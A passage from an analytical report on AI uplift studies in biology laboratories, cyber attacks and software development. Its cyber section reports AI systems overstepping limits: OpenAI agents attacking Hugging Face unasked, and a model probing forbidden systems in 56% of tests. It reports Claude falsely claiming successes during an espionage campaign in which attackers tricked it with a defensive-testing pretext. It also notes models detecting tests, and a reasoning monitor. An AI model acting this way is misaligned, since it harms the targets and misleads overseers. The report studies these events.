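The revision result is harder to interpret than the comparison of new plans. Nobody in the trial spent a second day revising without the model, so a better second draft could be due to the model or the extra day. The baseline is also narrower than Amazon's definition suggests, because people without the model had a traditional search engine, while other companies' chatbots are public tools too. The trial measured the model's advantage over search, which may be much larger than its advantage over a rival chatbot.

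The largest reported gain comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study of biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI models also "exceeded trained experts on several benchmarks", according to Scale AI, whose research group took part in the study.

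Even so, the models working alone often did better than the people who used them, as in the British medical trial. On written tasks, the novices contributed little and sometimes made the results worse. Laboratory work requires much more of the operator.

### Ten beginners at Los Alamos

According to METR (2026), by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was still unclear whether such a model could help a beginner do the laboratory work.

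*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a common, safe procedure that takes about three days. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT o1. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it.

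A difference of two people is far too small to be significant, and the researchers presented the study as a pilot. They also helped anyone who got stuck, which makes the groups' results more alike. After second attempts, four of the five people in the ChatGPT group had succeeded. The paper reports three successes in the control group, but the attempts it describes add up to two.

The researchers' observations were the more useful part of the pilot. While preparing for it, they had tried a version of ChatGPT that handled video and sound, expecting beginners to prefer it. The volunteers found it distracting and went back to text. It also repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. ChatGPT o1 didn't have this problem, but its answers were often so detailed that reading them slowed people down.

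Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the procedure had been too easy, since most people could probably complete it without AI. They recommend tasks that few or no people in the control group can finish. They also suggest dividing the work into segments that every participant attempts, even after failing the previous one, so that researchers can see where the AI helps.

### The Active Site trial

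*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run for the research organisation Active Site. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. None had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. About four in five were undergraduates, and half of the participants came from biological fields.

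The five tasks modelled building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received the goals but no instructions, and had to choose the supplies they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

All participants had four hours of training in using AI models before being randomly assigned to a group. One group, of 76, had only the internet, and the researchers blocked every known AI tool, including the AI summaries in search results. This control condition is close to OpenAI's 2021 baseline. The other group, of 77, had the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

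The main measure was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

The researchers had expected many more people to finish. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. In a separate survey, experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. This sequence was too hard to show a difference between the groups, whereas the Los Alamos task had been too easy.

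The results for individual tasks were more informative. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 79.7% to 62.5%. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because people may have dropped out of the two groups for different reasons.

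Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, the true value has a 95% chance of lying in that interval. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason for some caution.

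The statistical model's estimated gain was 1.42 per task but only 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so the trial provides no evidence that gains multiply over a long project. If the per-task gain applied separately to each of three tasks in a row, the combined gain would be 1.42³, or about 2.9.

The AI group also got further before failing, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. As with the consultants who used GPT-4, uplift would therefore look larger under a threshold based on steps than under one based on the finished result. The extra steps matter for risk because someone who nearly succeeds in eight weeks might succeed in sixteen.

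Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect", along with signs of modest help. That is a fair reading for the models and people tested. If a policy depended on whether a model doubles novices' success, the result wouldn't settle the question, because both intervals include a doubling.

### Why the models didn't help more

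People in the AI group sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source, which makes sense for skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that the models would have helped them.

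One common explanation is tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by practice and can't easily write down. If that is the main barrier, improving written advice won't help novices much more. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested this explanation on one of the tasks. Their team, from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, read the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models.

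The task had a planning step, which people could do entirely at a computer, and a hands-on step. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis recorded 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 finished the task, so nearly four in five of those 56 appeared to fail at the hands-on step.

But many people had asked for several materials, only some of them correct, and the notebooks showed that they often went on to use the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues recoded everyone by the materials they used in their final attempt. By that count, 27 people had chosen wrongly and 33 correctly. Four of the 33 used the wrong method, which left 29 with a plan that could have worked.

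| | Original coding | After recoding |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had a workable choice or plan | 56 | 29 |
| Finished the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success at the hands-on step | 21% | up to 41% |

Of the 48 people who asked for materials and failed, 31 had plans that could not have worked at any level of practical skill. The other 17 had workable plans but still failed, so practical skill remained a barrier, though a smaller one than it appeared in the original coding.

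The 41% is an upper estimate because the people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory. If all 60 had received a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12, or 32% of the AI group rather than 16%. The true effect of better advice would probably be smaller.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, which is hard for a novice to notice. Hong and colleagues add that experts write biology benchmark questions in technical language, so a high score may be a poor measure of how well a model helps a novice.

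The quality of the prompts also mattered. Mid-2025 models handled poor prompts much less well than 2026 models do, according to Rodriguez and colleagues, and 2026 models no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes. Users need less skill when a model can work out what a vague question means. The same novice could therefore do better with a newer model without having learned anything, and a 2025 trial would understate what that person can do with it.

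This is still evidence about advice, and nobody appears to have repeated the laboratory trial with 2026 models. In the British medical trial, people discarded about half of the correct suggestions they received, so better advice doesn't automatically produce better results. The recoded counts also cover only the AI group, so by themselves they don't show how often people with only the internet made the same planning mistakes.

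Practice with AI could matter too. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, even though the models could interpret images and some of the work required judging by eye whether cells looked healthy. But in the cell-growing task, people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, did not do significantly better. So encouraging heavier use may achieve little unless people also learn to ask better questions.

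Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes get past the barrier, but it doesn't show how often this happens, and making an explosive is a different problem from making a virus.

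### Are novices the right people to test?

Some biosecurity writers think trials with novices test the wrong people. They argue that people who already know some biology should benefit from a new model earlier, because they ask better questions and recognise bad answers. If companies wait until untrained people succeed, they may act years after the model has become useful to someone more dangerous.

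The argument has some historical support. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had members with scientific training, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. This suggests that even trained people can lack a particular piece of knowledge that a model might supply. The FBI concluded that a senior American biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

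Companies also worry about skilled users. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It also launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked, partly because sophisticated actors can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. In September 2026, it published case studies of misuse related to biological weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* says the cases involved scientific researchers. Press accounts differ on whether these researchers did more than attempt such work.

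There are far more novices than experts. Suppose that one person in a million would try to kill a great many people with a pathogen if they could. That would be 300 people in a population of 300 million, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with doctorates in biology. The two groups would pose an equal risk only if the average expert who tried were expected to do 1,500 times as much damage as the average novice who tried.

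A factor of 1,500 could easily be too small to be decisive. Only about one in twenty of Active Site's novices completed the core tasks, even with a fully equipped laboratory and all the supplies, which a novice working in secret would have to obtain first. If almost no novices can succeed, having 300 of them adds little risk, and an expert who lacks one piece of knowledge may be a greater concern. The calculation also assumes that violent intent is equally common in both groups and that people act alone, but a group like Aum can recruit the experts it needs.

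The argument for worrying about novices because there are so many of them becomes stronger as models improve. If a new model raised novices' chance of success from one in a million to one in a hundred, the size of the group would matter a great deal. This is a good reason to keep testing novices even if experts are the greater danger today.

Trials provide little evidence on whether novices or experts gain more. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, the experts' average gain was over three times the students', but neither gain was distinguishable from zero. Active Site found no sign that prior biology experience changed the benefit on the cell-growing task, but it had little chance of detecting such an effect because 84% of its participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of experience. The computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues suggests that novices can gain a great deal on written problems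 well before they gain much in a laboratory, so who benefits first may depend on the task.

Expert trials are harder to run. One biologist may have three years of experience and another twenty, and in a small trial random assignment could easily put more of the veterans in one group. A crossover design reduces this problem. Each expert does one task with the model and a similar task without it, and half of them start with the model. However, the two tasks must be equally difficult, and experts who start with the model may carry what they learned into the second task.

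Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies already cover novices at the lower level and people with expertise at the higher one. People with intermediate skills have received less attention. Amazon's and Active Site's rules would both have excluded a biology graduate with a year of laboratory experience. There are many more such graduates than people with doctorates in biology, and they are much more capable than Active Site's beginners. They could take part in the same safe laboratory tasks.

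## Cyber attacks: from assisted people to unattended models

A model can advise a beginner on biology, but someone still has to do the laboratory work. A cyber attack happens on computers, so a model with suitable software tools can carry out the steps itself, and developers can define a threshold without including a human operator. OpenAI does this for the higher of its two cyber levels.

### The person's part in High and Critical

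An exploit is a program or technique that takes advantage of a flaw in software. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A hardened system has extra defences against attack.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. OpenAI doesn't specify whose bottlenecks count. A criminal gang with one programmer and an intelligence agency with hundreds face different bottlenecks, so a model could help the gang a great deal and the agency very little.

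A model reaches Critical if, "without human intervention", it can find flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and develop working zero-day exploits for them. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

Automation already appears in the definition of High, but a person may still choose the targets, start the operation and step in when it goes wrong. At Critical, that person supplies a goal at most. The targets also become harder, so the two levels differ in both the operator and the task:

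| | A person directs the model | Nobody directs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably hardened targets | High | High, plus "long-range autonomy", which OpenAI studies but gives no levels |
| Hardened critical systems | High | Critical |

OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model or uses it widely inside the company. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that are good enough.

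A person directing a High model can already achieve a lot against a hardened system. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a security model that OpenAI rated High, to find two previously unknown flaws in Google's Chrome browser, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026). Together, the flaws could let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer.

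One reason to set the threshold at models that need no human intervention is that skilled researchers are scarce, while anyone with enough computing power can run many copies of a model. A model that works without a researcher could therefore greatly increase the number of attacks. But the most dangerous attackers already employ skilled people, and a model that needs an occasional hint is nearly as useful to them as one that needs none. OpenAI's Critical level for biology also covers models that help an expert, but its Critical level for cybersecurity does not.

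### The evidence on GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI warned that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical threshold. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the most relevant evidence, which comes from tests on a browser and on the core of an operating system. A researcher working with an AI agent normally suggests ideas, points it to a promising part of the software and stops it from following dead ends. OpenAI barred its experts from doing any of this and allowed them only to supervise Astra for safety and check its results. Astra received a goal, the source code, common research tools and web access, and it could delegate work to up to 64 other agents.

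Astra produced a working browser exploit after 29 hours. The experts then found that the test version lacked some of the public release's protections. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found several previously unknown flaws in the operating system and, within 12 hours, had an exploit that gave an ordinary user much greater privileges.

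The browser test included some human help, since the experts noticed the missing protections. An attacker would probably have learned this when the exploit failed on a real browser, so the help seems slight.

The benchmark results are harder to interpret. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws, but OpenAI suspects that the model had learned about some of them in training. In one task it failed to use the intended flaw, then recalled a different known flaw and succeeded with that. OpenAI therefore built a second set of 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days while doing so.

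Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

The evidence that Astra can work without an operator is stronger than the evidence that it can break into "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI doesn't define "many" or "hardened", and its policy allows a holistic judgement. Rating the model Critical was the cautious choice. OpenAI also decided its new safeguards were good enough, and began releasing Astra two days after the announcement.

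Some evidence at this level still comes from assisted people. OpenAI has also rated GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, as Critical. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that the company's researchers used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. That figure describes what the researchers and the model achieved together.

### NeuroGrid: 958 human teams and 120 AI teams

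To measure how much AI helps people in this field, we need results from people working with and without it. Hack The Box, a company that trains security staff, collected such results in November 2025 at NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges. Its *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, published in March 2026, compares 958 human-only teams with 120 teams of AI agents working under human oversight. Every team had attempted at least one challenge.

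| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate divided by human teams' |
|---|---|
| All | 3.2 |
| Top 25% | 2.84 |
| Top 10% | 2.3 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 |

The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. In the top 5%, the AI teams were about four times as fast. Hack The Box concludes that AI mainly makes elite teams faster, while letting beginners solve challenges they otherwise couldn't.

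The 3.2 is an average of 36 ratios, one for each challenge, so challenges that few teams solve can have a large effect on it. Suppose there were only two challenges, and AI teams solved the easy one 80% of the time and human teams 60%, a ratio of 1.33. On the hard one the rates are 5% and 1%, a ratio of 5. The average ratio is about 3.2, although AI teams solve only 1.4 times as many challenges overall. In the real contest, among teams that completed at least one challenge, the solve rates were 27% for AI teams and 16% for human teams, a ratio of about 1.7.

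A bigger problem is that teams chose whether to enter with AI. People who set up AI agents for a security contest may be more committed than the average entrant. More than half of the human teams in the comparison solved nothing. Without random assignment, such differences in commitment and skill are mixed up with the effect of the AI. The bias could also make that effect look smaller than it is, if some of the best specialists preferred to compete without AI.

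Strong teams seem to choose to use AI. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that in a 2026 contest, 17 of the top 25 teams had accounts for AI agents. Hack The Box acknowledges that this doesn't prove the agents made those teams better.

Self-selection also undermines the conclusion about experts. Hack The Box sorted teams into tiers by their results in the contest, and an AI team's result includes the AI's help. The top AI teams may have had excellent agents and ordinary operators. Part of the fall from 3.2 to 1.69 may also be arithmetic, because the ratio can't be very high when human teams already solve most challenges. To find out whether experts gain less from AI, the organisers could rank teams by past results and randomly assign AI within each rank.

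For a similar reason, the best human team's win is weak evidence. There were eight times as many human teams, so they were much more likely to include an exceptional one. Nobody knows how the winning team would have done with AI.

Lower-ranked AI teams in the contest were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Hack The Box linked this to limited oversight and limited skill with the tools, which hints that the overseers affected the results. The report doesn't include agents with no overseer, so the size of the overseers' contribution is unknown.

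### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected attackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Some of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and described it that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

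In its summary, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, the law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the group had convinced Claude it was helping a security firm with defensive testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work by itself. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation, such as whether to go on to the next stage. Claude sometimes claimed successes it hadn't achieved, so someone had to check its claims.

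Some outside security researchers doubted this account. Anthropic had not published the technical traces that other defenders normally use to check such a report, and some found it hard to believe that attackers were getting so much more out of the model than everyone else. Anthropic also sells the model, so it has some interest in the model seeming capable. The estimate may still be right, but it rests only on Anthropic's reading of its own records.

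Even if the 90% figure is accurate, it doesn't establish whether the campaign showed the group's capability or the model's. It measures the model's share of the work, which is different from uplift. If the group could have broken into the same organisations with more staff and a few more months, the model saved labour without making anything new possible. The figure also doesn't show what Claude could have done alone, because a month-long operation can depend on a human decision that takes a minute, such as choosing a target.

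In the notation S(m, h, e, t), the campaign is one observation of a model used by a skilled, well-supported group. It has no baseline and provides little evidence about what a novice could do with the same model. The campaign fits OpenAI's description of High fairly well, because Claude did work that would otherwise limit how many organisations a group can attack at once. It is poor evidence for Critical, because people made decisions throughout.

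### A simulated network with no operator

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) removed those people from the test. Its simulation, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company's network, from initial exploration to full control. AISI estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours. In results from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average.

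In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. If the two Mythos versions were equally good, a gap as large as 3 against 6 would occur by chance about 37% of the time. But, as AISI points out, an estimate can change between versions of one model, so a threshold result needs to specify the version as well as the model's name.

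These results come much closer than the espionage campaign to showing what a model can do by itself. People still built the simulation, set the goal and provided the harness, but nobody stepped in when the model went wrong. The simulation was also easier than some real networks. AISI is building harder simulations with active defences, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

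Some arithmetic shows how much an occasional rescue could matter. Suppose that every step has the same chance p of success, that steps are independent, and that one failure ends the attempt. The chance of finishing all 32 steps is

p³²

For this to equal 30%, p must be about 96.3%. Now suppose an operator can fix one failed step and let the model continue. The chance of finishing becomes

p³² + 32 · p³¹ · (1 − p)

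which is about 67%. With two rescues it is about 89%, and with four it is about 99%. The operator would do at most four of the 32 steps, so the model would do at least 87% of the work. Yet without the operator, seven attempts in ten would fail.

Real steps differ in difficulty, and the formula predicts an average of about 18 completed steps, fewer than the 22 AISI observed. The operator must also notice the failure and know how to fix it, which a novice often couldn't do. Still, the calculation suggests that four to six human decisions could greatly affect whether an espionage operation succeeds. It also suggests that a model's low score without an operator is weak evidence of what an expert could do with it.

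The need for an operator might disappear quickly. By the same formula, raising p from 96.3% to 98.4% doubles the chance of finishing alone, from 30% to 60%. A developer who measured only individual steps could easily miss an improvement of two percentage points.

### Attacks that nobody requested

The espionage group wanted to break into its targets, and AISI told the models to attack the simulated network. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the agents "were not instructed to target Hugging Face", so a threshold based on a user's intent would not have covered the attack.

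The Critical definition covers a model with this ability, since it requires no malicious user. But the definition concerns what a model can do, and a developer also needs to know how often the model would do it unasked. OpenAI tested this by giving models very hard or impossible tasks alongside systems they weren't supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

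The Astra result is encouraging, but OpenAI cautions that passing such tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable elsewhere, partly because models can detect that they are being tested. Checking customers' identities wouldn't help with this risk. OpenAI therefore added a system that monitors Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task, even when the user has asked for nothing harmful.

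## Software developers: when the people and the baseline change during the study

Teams in the NeuroGrid contest chose whether to use AI, but in METR's 2025 trial with software developers, a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed on each task. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Within a year METR was struggling to repeat the experiment, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

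### A coin flip for each task

The 16 developers regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour for work they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features.

Each developer listed tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI before a coin flip decided whether AI was allowed on it. The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, averaging two hours per task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could use a search engine but no generative AI. The recorded time included any revisions made after another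 developer reviewed the work.

The developers defined their tasks before learning whether they could use AI. Otherwise, they might have split the AI tasks into smaller pieces or picked easier ones. Because the study randomised tasks instead of people, each developer worked both with and without AI. If it had split the developers into two groups of eight, one unusually fast programmer could have skewed the result.

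Becker and colleagues measured the effect as a change in time:

change = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

A negative number means that AI saved time. For a task that takes an hour without AI, the forecasts and the result work out as follows:

| | Change in time | Time for a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% | 37 minutes |
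| Forecast by the developers | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 71 minutes |

The estimated slowdown was 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, so it could have been trivial or severe. Dividing the two average times gives 34%, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the researchers corrected for this. Other reasonable calculations also showed a slowdown.

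The developers were generally decent at forecasting how long tasks would take, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual time, where 1 would be perfect. But they misjudged AI's effect on their speed, and after weeks of using it they still believed it had saved them time. This may be partly because nobody did the same task twice, so no developer saw how long the other way would have taken. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Some said the work took less effort, which may have made it feel quicker, but the trial can't establish that this caused the mistake. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study does not fully explain the gap between belief and result.

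This is a serious problem for any threshold that a company checks by asking staff how much faster they work, as AI companies' internal surveys do. The sixteen developers' results show that experienced professionals can be wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, but the sample is too small to show how large such errors usually are.

### Why AI slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their code very well, and AI slowed them more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complicated. Developers reported that the AI didn't use unwritten knowledge of how their project did things. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The fifth explanation is over-optimism.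 Someone who expects AI to save time may keep using it on tasks where it doesn't.

Most of these explanations concern the match between the developer and the code. The trial tested developers whose results without the model were already about as good as anyone's, so it provides little evidence about programmers who are new to a project. Becker and colleagues say their result is consistent with large gains on unfamiliar code or small new projects.

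Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but inexperience with the tools may not explain the slowdown. Those who had used Cursor slowed down by a similar amount, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The researchers warn against relying on any one of these comparisons, because splitting 16 people into subgroups leaves very few in each. Fifty hours may also be too short, given that one person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested six months.

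The results also depended on the standard of work required. In preliminary tests, AI agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet and working alone could often write the core of a fix for these projects, but they typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's formatting rules. Those agents could have met a threshold that required working code while failing one that required an acceptable contribution.

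The trial tested the AI tools available from February to June 2025. Developers now use much more capable ones, so it would be a mistake to cite the 19% as evidence about current models. The obvious way to get up-to-date evidence was to run the trial again.

### Developers who wouldn't go without

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. By February 2026 its researchers had concluded that the design no longer gave a reliable answer (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*).

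| Developers | Study began | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same 16 | August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer estimates suggest that AI saves developers time, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR (2026) thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

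The problem was which developers took part and which tasks they submitted. A growing share of developers said they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, even for pay. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse, but METR attributes most of the change to developers expecting more from AI.

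Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to two hours each. Using AI on all ten tasks reduces the total from 100 hours to 68, a saving of 32%. If the developer withholds two of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the estimated saving falls to 20%, because the remaining eight tasks take 64 hours instead of 80. If the developer withholds all four, the estimated saving is zero. In each case, assigning tasks by coin flip still gives a fair estimate for the submitted tasks, but not for all of the developer's work.

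Some of the bias arose after tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers mostly abandon the long tasks, the completed ones make work without AI look faster than it is. Time had also become harder to record. A developer who starts an agent and works on something else for an hour could log that hour or leave it out, and that choice could determine whether AI appears to save time.

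METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true benefit for these developers. That is plausible, but it assumes that people can tell which tasks AI helps with most. The first trial showed that developers could be badly wrong about AI's average effect, and they may be wrong about individual tasks too. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) adjusts for the tasks and developers the trial may have missed. It uses assumptions that deliberately favour a large benefit and arrives at a speed-up of about 20%, which is not meant as a best guess. Such an adjustment still depends on assumptions about people and tasks that the trial didn't observe.

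The baseline may also be changing. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after being used to taking an Uber. Bainbridge's point that manual skills fade without use could apply to programmers who rarely write code by hand. If it does, their unaided performance will fall, and a later trial will find more uplift from the same model. OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biology has the same weakness, because blocking AI tools doesn't bring back the habits people had then.

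Higher pay might bring reluctant developers back, and METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments that pay more. Developers inside an AI company might require very high pay, since the median survey respondent in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) would give up 40% of a team's headcount to keep coding agents for three months. Researchers could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect.

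METR has also looked for evidence that needs no control group. In February 2026, METR's Amy Deng examined 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff using Claude Code, to see whether they could set an upper limit on the productivity gain. Transcripts are easy to collect, and nobody has to give up AI. But they don't show how the same person would have done the work without it, so someone has to estimate that.

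### One task, two models

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, reports a pilot of a different design. Participants all worked on the same task, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. They had eight hours of active human time to make a fine-tuning script, which gives a model a short round of extra training, run as fast as possible.

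People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, a reported speed-up of 1.8 times. This figure compares the participants' working time, not the speed of their scripts. It applies to one level of performance, and the ratio could be different at an easier or harder one.

This design avoids much of what went wrong in the second trial. Participants can't withhold tasks, because METR sets the task. Nobody has to work without AI, so people who rely on it have less reason to decline to take part. Limiting active human time also suits work with agents better than asking developers how long a job took. But it doesn't limit calendar time. If one model works for longer without attention, its users could use few of their own hours and still wait days for the result.

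The 1.8 is a pilot estimate from one task. METR published it as a research note, which gets less review than its full research posts and doesn't necessarily represent the organisation's view. The task also suits AI unusually well, because an agent can change the script, time it and keep the change if the script runs faster. Research often has no measure as simple as run time, and a better model's advantage there could be larger or smaller. We also can't compare the 1.8 with the 19% slowdown of 2025 to measure AI progress, because the tasks and the baselines were both different.

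The change of baseline is the largest cost of the new design. The pilot compares S(new model, h) with S(old model, h), and neither term is S(none, h). To find Fable 5's speed-up over no AI, we would need to know Opus 4.6's speed-up over no AI on the same task, and multiply:

(Fable 5 against no AI) = (Fable 5 against Opus 4.6) × (Opus 4.6 against no AI)

Suppose a threshold required people to work twice as fast as they would without AI. The pilot is consistent with Fable 5 either passing or falling short. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as they were without AI, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast and pass easily. If Opus 4.6 made no difference, Fable 5 would make them only 1.8 times as fast and fall short.

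Comparing each model only with the last one can also miss a large gain that builds up in small steps. If three successive models each make people 1.3 times as fast as the one before, no single comparison comes near a doubling, yet the total gain is 1.3³, or about 2.2. A company could multiply the gains together, but the uncertainty accumulates too. If each 1.3 could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of about 2 (1.5 raised to the square root of 3). The total could then be anywhere from about 1.1 to 4.4.

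Keeping one old model as a permanent comparison would avoid the multiplication. This would work until the company retired the model or people were no longer skilled at using it. Either change would bring back the problem METR had with developers working without AI. To judge a single release, though, comparing it with the previous model is enough and much easier.

### Which output counts

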